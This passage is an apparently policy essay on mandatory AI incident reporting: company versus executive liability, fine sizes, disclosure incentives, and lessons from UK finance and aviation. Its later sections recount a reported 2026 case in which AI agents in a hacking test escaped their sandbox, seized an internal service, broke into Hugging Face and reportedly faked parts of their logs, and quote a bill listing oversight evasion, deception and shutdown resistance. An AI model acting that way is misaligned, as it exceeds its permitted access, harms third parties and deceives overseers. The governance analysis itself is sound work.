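In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a US federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who cashed several cheques at a time. The trial judge had told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and colleagues knew the other parts, the bank knew all of it. Later courts have been more reluctant to combine employees' knowledge in this way when a crime requires intent. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because the state can seek a civil penalty without proving that anyone at the company meant to hide the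 incident.

A duty on the company also outlasts any manager's employment. AI researchers and executives change jobs often, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened. If the head of testing had left in July, the company would still have had the logs and could still have reported what they showed.

Companies can also punish their own staff more easily than the state can. They can read internal messages without a warrant and act on evidence that wouldn't persuade a jury. They can dismiss a manager or, if the contract allows it, cancel shares the manager has not yet received. If a large fine is likely, the board has a reason to find out who caused a delay, punish them, and pay for a system that gets bad news to the right people. The government then doesn't have to work out which of 20 people was responsible.

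The risk of scapegoating is perhaps the most persuasive argument. Prosecutors did not charge the chief executive in either the Davis-Besse or the Uber case. If executives faced personal penalties, an AI company could appoint a "head of regulatory disclosure" with no power to delay a launch, and let that person take the blame. It would gain nothing by doing so if the duty fell on the company alone.

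The Senior Managers Regime partly addresses this by requiring a firm to assign each function to the most senior person responsible for it. But a regulator has to check that the firm has done so honestly. A new AI regulator would need to understand how each developer really makes decisions before it could do that, while a duty on the company can work without that understanding.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

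In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the related argument that AI law should apply to developers, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most proposals would instead regulate models above a certain size or particular uses of AI, such as hiring.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to model thresholds mainly because they think computing power is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill. They also point out that some risks don't come from any one model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm badly, fail to vet a new employee who turns out to be a saboteur, or quietly abolish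 an internal safety committee.

SB 53 defines each critical safety incident in terms of a frontier model, so the theft of an algorithm that would let a rival build dangerous models might not count as one, however serious. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything they are training, storing or using. They would also report between those dates if they made a decision likely to involve a big gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This duty would be closer to the open-ended disclosure that British bank managers owe their regulators than to California's list of incidents.

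But Ball and Ramakrishnan do not argue that liability should stop at the company. They compare regulating companies with regulating models or uses, not with regulating executives, and they list a chief risk officer who reports to the board as one possible requirement without endorsing it. Their best analogy, banking, also counts against placing the duty on the company alone. Banking is the standard example of regulating whole institutions, yet Britain added personal duties because supervising the institutions had not been enough.

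### Protecting companies that report

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, worry that penalties could make companies less open. A developer that reports an incident may hand evidence to people who want to sue it, and a duty to disclose test results might discourage some companies from testing rigorously. A personal duty could have the same effect on managers. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from protection against penalties and lawsuits, but the problem is real for any company with something embarrassing to report.

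One proposal combines a safe harbour with penalties for companies that misreport negligently or deliberately. The safe harbour, modelled on existing ones in environmental and financial regulation, would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. A company would then be better off reporting than staying silent, provided that the protection had some value and the penalty was large enough to affect its decision.

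They also suggest ways to encourage reporting without changing liability. Only developers that share safety information would receive it from other developers. Companies could remove their names from the reports that competitors see, while the government would receive the full version. In a voluntary scheme, developers could pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith.

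The scope of a safe harbour is harder to settle. ARI says that no developer should be "penalized for a truthful disclosure alone", but it would not let compliance with the rules protect a company from claims over the harm itself. The Australian inquiry's limited-use protection would similarly let regulators penalise a company using evidence they had found independently. SB 53 offers less protection than either. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, but does not generally bar the attorney general from using a report against the company that sent it.

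The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, shows how far legislators could take the idea. A developer would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company that had published both would owe victims nothing for a disaster it caused through carelessness, even if it had not warned anybody about the danger.

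### Eight minutes of revenue

The main weakness of the American laws is their small fines. Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. At that rate, California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation equals about 24 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.95 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

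Whether a fine deters silence also depends on how likely the company is to get caught. Suppose a developer finds a serious failure, and reporting it would cost $50 million in delays and legal claims. If the developer says nothing and the state finds out, the developer pays the same $50 million plus the fine. Silence is cheaper on average whenever p × (C + F) is less than C, where C is the cost of reporting, F is the fine and p is the chance of discovery.

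With a fine of $1 million, silence is cheaper than disclosure unless the chance of discovery is above about 98%. With a fine of $1.95 billion, that threshold drops to 2.5%. If the chance of discovery is one in four, the fine has to exceed $150 million to make disclosure cheaper.

A safe harbour strengthens the incentive to report. Suppose it cut the cost of reporting from $50 million to $10 million, while a company caught hiding the failure still paid the full $50 million plus the fine. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, silence would cost at least $12.5 million on average, so reporting would be cheaper even without a fine. With a one-in-ten chance, the fine would have to exceed $50 million, which is 50 times California's maximum and nearly 17 times the most New York or Illinois can fine a repeat offender.

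The calculation leaves out some reasons to report. A company that hides a danger may lose customers when the truth comes out and face larger claims from victims. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach even though it apparently faced no fine for staying silent. Most people who run AI companies presumably also care whether their products hurt anyone. The figures show only that the fines in the state laws give the largest companies almost no additional reason to report.

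A personal penalty avoids this problem of scale, because a chief executive barred from running an AI company loses the same job whether the company earns $1 billion or $65 billion.

### Whether larger fines would be enough

Supporters of a duty on the company can reply that legislators chose to make the fines small. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. The final law cut both by 90%. Even $30 million is only about four hours of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year.

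A percentage of turnover works better, because the fine grows with the company. The EU's 3% would be enough to deter silence in the example above even if the Commission caught only one silent company in 30. But the percentage applies to the previous financial year, so the maximum fine lags behind in an industry that grows this fast. If a company had turnover of $20 billion last year and now earns revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, the maximum is $600 million, or a little over three days of current revenue. Legislators could fix that by using the most recent quarter instead, without making executives personally liable.

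A high maximum doesn't guarantee a high fine, and the usual fine for a late report would not frighten an executive. European data protection law lets regulators fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to report a data breach within 72 hours. In December 2020 Ireland's regulator fined Twitter €450,000, less than an hour and a half of its revenue, for reporting a breach late and documenting it badly. The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late, a delay not much shorter than OpenAI's of about 29 days. Neither company had tried to hide a catastrophe, and regulators might be much harsher with one that did. Ireland's regulator did fine Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 over transfers of personal data to the United States.

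A large fine also has to influence the people who decide whether to report. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1993 that a company has limited power over its employees, because the worst it can usually do is dismiss them. If an employee would gain more by breaking the law than they would lose by being dismissed, fining the company may not stop them, and penalties on the individual can help. A manager who owns millions of dollars in company shares and expects a successful launch to raise the share price may be in this position.

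The problem is greater at the top of the company, where there may be nobody who can dismiss an executive. Meta's board could not easily discipline Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls most of the votes. But he also owns about 13% of the company. An EU fine of 3% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion would be around $6 billion. His share of that loss would be nearly $800 million, far more than any fine a regulator would be likely to impose on him personally. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. If that is still true, no fine on OpenAI would cost him anything directly.

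## Whether personal penalties bring out information or discourage looking for it

The main reason for adding a personal penalty is that a fine on a company may hardly affect the executive who decides whether to report. If executives already have a report of a dangerous failure, a personal penalty gives them a reason to pass it on. But it may also discourage them from ordering the tests that would produce such a report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through its old logs. If it had not looked, nobody could have punished its managers for staying silent about the breach.

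### Disclosure rules and the incentive to test

The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modeled this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, companies sell products without knowing how dangerous they are. Each company can pay to find out, and customers can't see which ones have. The law either lets companies choose what to disclose or makes them disclose everything they learn.

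If disclosure is voluntary, companies announce good test results and keep quiet about bad ones. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of silence, because some silent companies haven't tested anything, and a company with a bad result can be mistaken for one of them. Compulsory disclosure means companies can't conceal bad results, so testing is worth less to them.

An example with invented figures illustrates the effect in the paper's case of a straight-line demand curve. Suppose a company would earn $16 million if customers knew its product was fairly safe, $4 million if they knew it was dangerous, and $9 million if they knew nobody had tested it. If the two test results are equally likely, testing under compulsory disclosure raises the company's expected profit from $9 million to $10 million.

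Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of all companies test. Customers distrust silence, so a silent company earns only about $7.1 million. A company that tests earns $16 million after a good result and $7.1 million after a bad one, or about $11.6 million on average. Testing is worth about $4.4 million, more than four times as much as before.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society, and they found no simple condition for choosing between them. They say compulsory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could also control how much companies test, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

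The model is about disclosure to customers, and its case for making disclosure voluntary is weaker when the audience is a safety regulator. Voluntary disclosure does better in the model only because more testing produces more good news for customers. The bad news, which is mostly what a safety regulator needs, stays hidden.

The warning about testing, however, probably matters more for AI than it does in the model, where a company can't make its product safer after a bad result. An AI developer that finds a dangerous behaviour can retrain its system or add safeguards, even if it tells nobody, but it misses the chance to make these fixes if it never runs the test.

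### One executive and one test

A penalty for hiding a hazard can work as intended and still leave the regulator knowing nothing. In a simple example, an executive is deciding whether to order a safety test that has a 10% chance of finding a serious hazard. The test is worth 0.3 to the executive, in arbitrary units, because the results would help the engineers. Reporting a hazard would mean a loss of 5 for the executive, mostly from delays and awkward questions. Hiding it would carry a 20% chance of a penalty of 40, an expected loss of 8.

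An executive who knows about a hazard loses less by reporting it (5) than by hiding it (8). But the executive must first decide whether to order the test, which carries a 10% chance of a loss of 5. The expected loss of 0.5 is greater than the benefit of 0.3, so the executive doesn't order the test.

Increasing the penalty for hiding doesn't help. Even if it were 400, the executive would still report any known hazard at a cost of 5, and would still prefer not to know. Reducing the penalty brings the test back, but only by making it cheap to hide the result:

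| Penalty for hiding a hazard | Expected cost of hiding | Does the executive test? | What happens to a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | Below 3 | Yes | The company finds it and the regulator doesn't hear |
| 15 to 25 | 3 to 5 | No | Nobody finds it |
| Above 25 | Above 5 | No | Nobody finds it, although the executive would have reported it |

With these numbers, a penalty for hiding hazards, however large, isn't enough to make an executive both test for them and report them. The law also has to make staying ignorant worse for the executive or reporting less damaging.

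An executive does better to run the test once skipping it carries an expected penalty of more than 0.2. If a regulator had a 5% chance of noticing that the test was missing, a penalty above 4 would be enough. The law could instead penalise an executive only if a hazard they should have tested for later came to light. If one in five such hazards came to light, an executive who skipped the test would have a 2% chance of being caught, and the penalty would have to exceed 10, a quarter of the penalty for hiding. Either rule requires somebody to decide which tests a reasonable executive would have run. In UK finance, SC2 partly addresses this by requiring managers to make sure that bad news reaches them.

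The executive's loss from reporting is low enough once it falls below 3. A promise not to punish whatever the company reports removes only part of that loss. If a delayed launch accounts for 4 of the 5, the promise reduces the loss to 4, and testing still has an expected loss of 0.4. But the penalty for not testing then has to exceed only 0.1, so the two remedies work better together.

The executive also skips the tests most likely to find a hazard. If every test were worth 0.3, the executive would run those with less than a 6% chance of finding a hazard and skip the rest. Executives often have a hunch about which tests are likely to find one. Bar-Gill and Porat found a related problem in sales law in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017). Compulsory disclosure no longer produces the ideal amount of investigation when sellers know more than buyers before the sellers investigate.

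The example leaves out some strong reasons to test. An executive who would lose more than 10 in reputation or lawsuits if an untested hazard became known would order the test even without a legal penalty. Developers also need to test their models to improve them, and the records that show whether an agent can do useful work may also show it breaking into a server. The tests most likely to be skipped are those that serve only safety, such as searching old logs for break-ins that nobody has complained about.

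Under American patent law, courts can triple the damages against a company that infringes a patent wilfully. At Federal Trade Commission hearings in 2002, some participants said they avoided reading competitors' patents for this reason. Their testimony shows that a penalty that depends on knowledge can make people avoid information they could easily get, though it doesn't show how common the practice was.

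### Fines that punish a company for monitoring its staff

A similar problem arises if a company has to pay for everything its employees do wrong. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. The recordings deter some fraud, but they also help the government prove the remaining fraud, for which the firm is liable.

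In their example, five employees break the law if the firm doesn't monitor them, and the government detects one offence in five. The firm therefore expects to pay one fine. Monitoring cuts the number of offences to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines as well as the cost of monitoring. A larger fine widens the gap. The firm will not monitor, even though monitoring would prevent two of the five offences.

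Monitoring doesn't always backfire like this. In another version of the example, monitoring reduces the offences from five to two and raises the chance of detection to one in three, so the firm's expected fines fall by a third. But society gains much more than the firm does, because offences fall by three-fifths. A fine equal to the expected harm would therefore still produce too little monitoring.

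Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to make liability depend partly on how well the firm monitors, investigates and reports. Suppose a firm pays no fine if it monitors properly, but otherwise pays twice the cost of monitoring for each offence the government detects. If it expects one such fine when it doesn't monitor, then monitoring costs half as much as not monitoring. They prefer a mixed system, in which the penalty starts high and falls if the firm has carried out these duties, but never reaches zero, so that the firm still has a reason to prevent offences as well as detect them.

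Their solution depends on courts or regulators being able to recognise proper monitoring. They argue that even a badly specified duty is better than none, because it will produce some monitoring. Such a duty also makes a firm's threats more believable. A broker who knows that the firm records calls may doubt that anybody listens to them, but would doubt it less if the firm faced a heavy penalty for not listening.

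The paper deals with penalties on companies and leaves managers to later work, but its reasoning also applies to a manager who has to answer for everything in their area. In UK finance, the duty of responsibility avoids the perverse effect, at least as written, because a manager who took reasonable steps isn't liable. A law that punished AI executives for every break-in by an agent, however hard they had looked, would discourage log searches like OpenAI's, whereas a law that punished them for failing to search would encourage them.

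### Penalising employees as well as companies

*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) examines what a penalty on an individual adds when the company is already liable for all the harm. In its main example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm and has a 4% chance of happening if an employee is careless, but only a 1% chance if the employee takes care. Taking care is well worth it because it costs the employee $2,000 in effort and reduces the expected harm by $15,000.

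The company wants the employee to take care, but after an accident it can at most withhold their pay. The job has to be worth $30,000 to the employee after the cost of effort, so the company would need to pay a careful employee $32,323 if there is no accident. A careless employee on the same terms would expect to earn $31,030 without the effort. The employee therefore chooses to be careless, and the company's total cost, including its liability for accidents, is $50,000.

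Now suppose the state can also fine the employee $100,000 after an accident. The company has to raise the wage to $33,333 to make up for this risk, but carelessness would now leave the employee with an expected $28,000, so the employee takes care. The company's total cost falls to $38,000, so it is better off when the state can punish its staff, even though it has to pay them more.

The employee in this model is fined after an accident regardless of what they knew. A penalty like this gives an executive a reason to look for dangers, because ignorance doesn't protect them. A penalty for concealment applies only to people who know there is something to conceal, so it gives an executive a reason not to look. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the two papers by Polinsky and Shavell.

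The authors would punish employees only for negligence but make companies pay for all the harm they cause. If the standard is clear, almost everybody meets it, so the threat of prison costs society very little. For AI, this would mean a personal penalty for executives who fail to run the tests that a reasonable executive would run. But the authors warn that the case for personal penalties weakens if courts make mistakes, because employees may then take excessive care or avoid useful work. Courts would probably make many mistakes about AI, a new field where experts disagree about which tests matter.

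Companies can themselves make dismissal a harsher penalty by paying executives more, but *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability Given the Limited Ability of Corporations* (Shavell, 1997) describes this as only a partial remedy.

### What people under the Senior Managers Regime report

These models show what could happen but not how often it happens. The largest body of evidence about personal accountability in UK finance comes from the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA surveyed a balanced sample of 140 banks and insurers, interviewed practitioners, asked its supervisors for their views and examined its records.

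When surveyed on whether the regime had meaningfully changed behaviour in the industry, 94% of the 117 senior managers who answered said it had changed behaviour for the better, as did 96% of the 119 firms that answered. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

The PRA itself advised caution about a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates. A manager who thought the regime was useless had little to gain by saying so to the body that approves senior managers. Neither the survey answers nor the responses to the 2023 discussion paper show whether regulators heard of problems sooner.

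In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid objects that the roughly 120 firms surveyed were less than 10% of the 1,500 that the PRA regulates. This is a weaker criticism, because a balanced sample of 120 can represent 1,500 firms fairly well. The more serious problem is that respondents were answering questions from their own regulator, which a larger sample would not have changed.

Two other surveys had similar results. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body separate from the regulators, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially if things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This result is more convincing because employees were judging their bosses rather than themselves, but the range of firms surveyed grew over the period and there was no comparison group outside the regime. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely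 to take risks* describes a survey by UK Finance, the banks' trade association, of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. The survey found that banks had become more cautious about risk, which could lead managers to report more or to write less down.

The PRA's own records are less encouraging. Firms notify the PRA when they discipline somebody for breaking a conduct rule, and the number of notifications is a rough measure of how readily firms volunteer bad news about their own people. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 about senior managers, a group that held around 7,850 posts. The PRA called the number modest but couldn't say what the right number would be. Senior managers may have behaved very well, or firms may have preferred not to discipline them formally.

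Some firms also told the PRA that they were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on a regulatory reference, and that employees were sensitive about such comments. The PRA thought firms might be using references in ways that were "unnecessarily punitive". A sympathetic boss has a reason not to record a mistake if doing so could end an employee's career. This is some of the best evidence from finance that personal consequences can suppress information, although it comes from discussions and the PRA gives no figures.

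Fear of a fine probably explains little of the change that managers describe. Over roughly the same period, the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020). A later study, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), found that the lack of enforcement appeared to matter little except as a signal. The regime may work mainly by making clear who must deal with a problem. If so, an AI law might get much of the benefit from statements of responsibilities, without severe penalties that give executives a reason to avoid learning about risks.

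### The missing causal study

Since 2020 several academics have examined whether the regime works, but none seems to have measured its causal effect on disclosure. Hickman's *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (2022) analysed the regime's design for signs that it was achieving its aims. Such an analysis can find loopholes but can't show how managers would have behaved without the regime. In the doctoral thesis *To what extent does a focus on accountability promote regulatory compliance*, Oniwinde (2024) described the effect of accountability on compliance in finance as only partly understood.

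A better study is possible in principle because the regime covered banks two years before insurers and three years before most other firms. Researchers could compare how reporting changed at banks with how it changed at firms not yet covered. They would need confidential records from the regulators and would have to account for the milder rules that already applied to insurers' senior managers.

An increase in reports to the regulator could mean that managers had become more open or that more was going wrong. A more useful measure would be the share of serious problems that the regulator first heard about from the firm, rather than from a customer, journalist or whistleblower. Another useful measure would be how long firms took to report problems after finding them. Neither would count problems that nobody found, so a study could show faster reporting and still miss a fall in testing.

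Even a good study would say little about the duty to disclose by itself, because that duty is older than the regime.

### Executives who sign the accounts

American company law has provided something closer to an experiment. In June 2002 the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, many of them by 14 August. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law that July, made certification permanent. Executives must also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention, so the law requires them to find out as well as to tell the truth.

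Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant stock market reaction either when executives signed by the August deadline or when they failed to. Share prices should have moved if a signature given under threat of punishment gave investors new information. Investors may already have known which companies had unreliable accounts, or they may have thought that a dishonest executive would sign anyway.

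Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, got a different result in a 2006 paper on 42 bank holding companies. Their share prices rose unusually when they certified before the deadline, but not when they waited until the deadline. She suggested that certification was more informative for banks because outsiders find it hard to judge what their loans are worth. If she is right, it might also be informative for AI developers, whose safety tests are even harder for outsiders to check. But her sample was small, and the banks chose when to certify.

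Share prices reflect only what investors learned, and a regulator would care more about whether executives changed how they ran their companies. In a 2008 paper, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared American companies before and after Sarbanes-Oxley. After the law passed, companies relied less on accounting adjustments to improve their reported profits and more on real decisions that also improved them, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Much else changed in those years, so the study can't show that certification caused either shift. But the findings fit the worry that executives who face a penalty for one way of hiding bad news will look for another.

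Sarah Rice, David Weber and Biyu Wu (2015) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts, comparing those that had already admitted weaknesses in their financial controls with those that had not. They found no evidence that the silent companies were more likely to be penalised. Lawsuits and changes of management were more common at the companies that had admitted a weakness, perhaps because the admission made it harder for executives to claim that they hadn't known. Those companies may also have had worse problems to begin with. But if executives believe that candour will count against them, even a criminal penalty for a false signature may not bring out much information.

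### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Aviation has encouraged reporting mainly by protecting the people who report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

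The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American pilots, set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but many pilots didn't want to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the information.

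The FAA also promises not to fine or suspend someone who reports a violation to NASA within ten days. The promise applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the person's first in five years. The FAA can still record that the person broke a rule. Reports have grown from about 400 a month in the early years to roughly 8,000 a month.

These figures show that many people will report their own mistakes when it is safe to do so. They don't show how many would have reported without the protection, because air traffic grew and the scheme became better known. They also can't show how common any kind of mistake is, because people choose whether to report.

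Danish air traffic controllers rarely reported their mistakes, because they risked punishment and exposure in the press. In 2001 parliament passed a law that made reports confidential and protected controllers who reported within 72 hours. The protection doesn't cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drink or drugs. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

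A before-and-after comparison in one small profession can't rule out other causes, such as publicity about the new law, and many of the extra reports were probably about minor events. But mistakes can hardly have become 60 times as common, so most of the increase must have come from controllers reporting what they would previously have kept to themselves.

Executives might not respond the same way. A pilot who reports a confusing landing approach makes their own next flight safer, and the report costs the airline very little. An executive who reports a dangerous model may have to delay a product worth billions of dollars, and no promise from a regulator would remove that cost. The aviation results are a better guide to how a developer's engineers would behave than to how its chief executive would.

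### Protection for reporters and penalties for suppression

People who want to protect those who report often cite aviation, and people who want personal penalties cite finance or criminal cases like that of the Gree executives, Loh and Chu. A law can protect people who report and also impose personal penalties, because these examples mostly involve different people and different acts. The aviation schemes protect people who admit their own mistakes, while Loh and Chu went to prison for keeping other people's reports of fires from the regulator.

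Denmark's law on reporting air traffic incidents is famous for being non-punitive, but controllers who don't report an incident can be punished. This makes staying silent riskier for them than reporting. The safe harbours proposed for AI companies work on the same principle when they include penalties for withholding information.

At a frontier developer, an engineer who set up a test badly and let an agent reach the internet could report the mistake without risking their job or a fine. The manager who received the report would have a personal duty to pass it on. Punishing the manager for withholding it wouldn't discourage the engineer from reporting, provided the engineer trusted the protection, and it might even encourage them, since a report is more worth making if somebody has to act on it.

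The two aims conflict when the person who should report is also the person to blame. Suppose a chief executive approved a test with weak safeguards and then learns that the AI agent being tested broke into a hospital's computers. Under a rule that only punishes silence, the executive has good reason to report. If the regulator can also use the report to punish the decision to run the test, the executive may keep quiet and hope nobody finds out. A limited-use rule like the one the Australian inquiry recommended would keep the report out of a case about the test, but would still let the regulator punish an executive who failed to report.

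Such protection will make it harder to punish some executives who took reckless decisions. The aviation schemes limit this problem by excluding deliberate violations and accidents. Excluding accidents works well enough in aviation, because a crash is obvious and investigators will examine the wreckage whether or not anybody reports it. But if an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the break-in may go unnoticed outside the company, so an AI law that copied this exclusion would remove protection in the cases where the regulator most needs somebody to come forward.

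## What would count as material safety information

A regulator can fairly punish an executive for staying silent only if the executive could have known what to report. In late May 2026 an internal team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents in training were reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. If the law had listed reportable events, a manager who heard about this would have looked for a matching entry. Under an open standard like SC4, the manager would have asked whether the regulator would reasonably expect to hear about it. A list gives a quicker answer but misses whatever its drafters didn't foresee. With an open standard, two honest managers could look at the same facts and disagree about whether to report them.

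### Principles and rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines the same choice for AI regulation in general. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better and suit a regulator that isn't yet sure what behaviour it wants, but they cost more to enforce. A law can also make some requirements more specific than others.

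Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles and moving towards rules over time. They assume, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can handle uncertainty about what the law requires.

The events of 2026 support the assumption about changing risks. The assumption about uncertainty is more doubtful if the duty falls on an individual. A company with a large legal department can cope with a vague rule, but a head of safety who could lose their career over it may not. The recommendation also depends on regulators and outside experts closely overseeing developers from the start, which a copy of SC4 without a supervisor would not provide.

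As a rough guide, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to draft and standards cost more to apply, so a rule makes sense for something that happens often. By the autumn of 2026 several developers had disclosed break-ins by AI agents during testing, so any list of reportable events should now include such break-ins. An open standard is still useful for events the list doesn't anticipate.

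### How bank managers know what to report

British financial regulation uses both approaches. The FCA's rulebook tells firms to report certain matters immediately, including anything that could seriously damage their reputation or stop them serving customers adequately. It also gives examples of what firms should disclose under their general duty to be open, such as a significant failure in their systems or controls, or a reorganisation that could greatly affect their risks. The FCA expects firms to raise such matters early, before they commit themselves.

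Managers have had since 2001 to learn from these examples and from supervisors' reactions, and SC4 covers whatever is left over.

A new AI regulator would have to supply its own examples of material information. The European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents in November 2025. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and write rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An official who reads the reports would soon learn which were useful and could tell developers.

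*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September 2026, explains which cases of unwanted model behaviour the company will disclose and includes six reports. A regulator could use the framework and reports as a starting point, but if it adopted the framework unchanged, OpenAI would be deciding what the regulator should expect to hear.

A regulator could also base guidance on the incidents of 2026, giving the date on which it would have wanted to be told about each one and explaining why. Managers would find this much more useful than a definition of "material".

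### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is the best test of how different definitions would work, because the company has published a detailed timeline. In its technical report, OpenAI describes warning signs from May onwards:

- On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents taking a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, another alert led responders to evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline, and the company resumed hacking tests two days later.
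- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said it had reported the attack to law enforcement.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected more suspicious activity. The next day it linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face.
- On 21 July, OpenAI told the public.

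OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had informed the bureau.

Under an SC4-style standard, a senior manager who knew of the link on 20 July would clearly have had to tell a regulator. The earlier dates are harder to judge. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of how its agents were communicating with one another. If so, they may not have known enough to breach SC4, although under a rule like SC2 a regulator could still ask why the warnings from May and June had not reached them.

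Hindsight is also a problem. After July any regulator would want to hear about agents getting onto the internet without permission, but in May a reasonable manager might have thought it was an engineering fault. The FCA's guidance on delegation accepts that a manager's judgement may turn out to be wrong, and an AI regulator would need to be at least as forgiving in its first years.

California's SB 53 apparently did not require a report of the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency services office, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the law's four categories could not apply because the attack caused no injuries and limited damage. Amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

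The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public reports in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A later investigation by the testing organisation METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue.

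The category excludes evaluations designed to provoke such deception. KQED takes this to exclude OpenAI's test, but Arnold and Llerena argue more convincingly that a test of hacking skill in a closed environment was not designed to make models deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. They mainly doubt whether the attack showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. A developer may need a long investigation to determine that, but incident reports are meant to prompt such investigations.

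The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death or serious harm to property, and the code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm briefing written two days after OpenAI's announcement, says the consequences of such an attack will determine whether it counts as a serious incident.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, whatever its consequences. The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, also took part, so the exemption may not cover the whole attack.

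### The Moran bill's list

A much broader list appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced about two weeks before the attack. Developers would have seven days to report any of the following:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist being shut down or gain unauthorised access to systems;
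- theft of a model's weights, or an attempt with a credible chance of success;
- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious consequences for national security or public safety;
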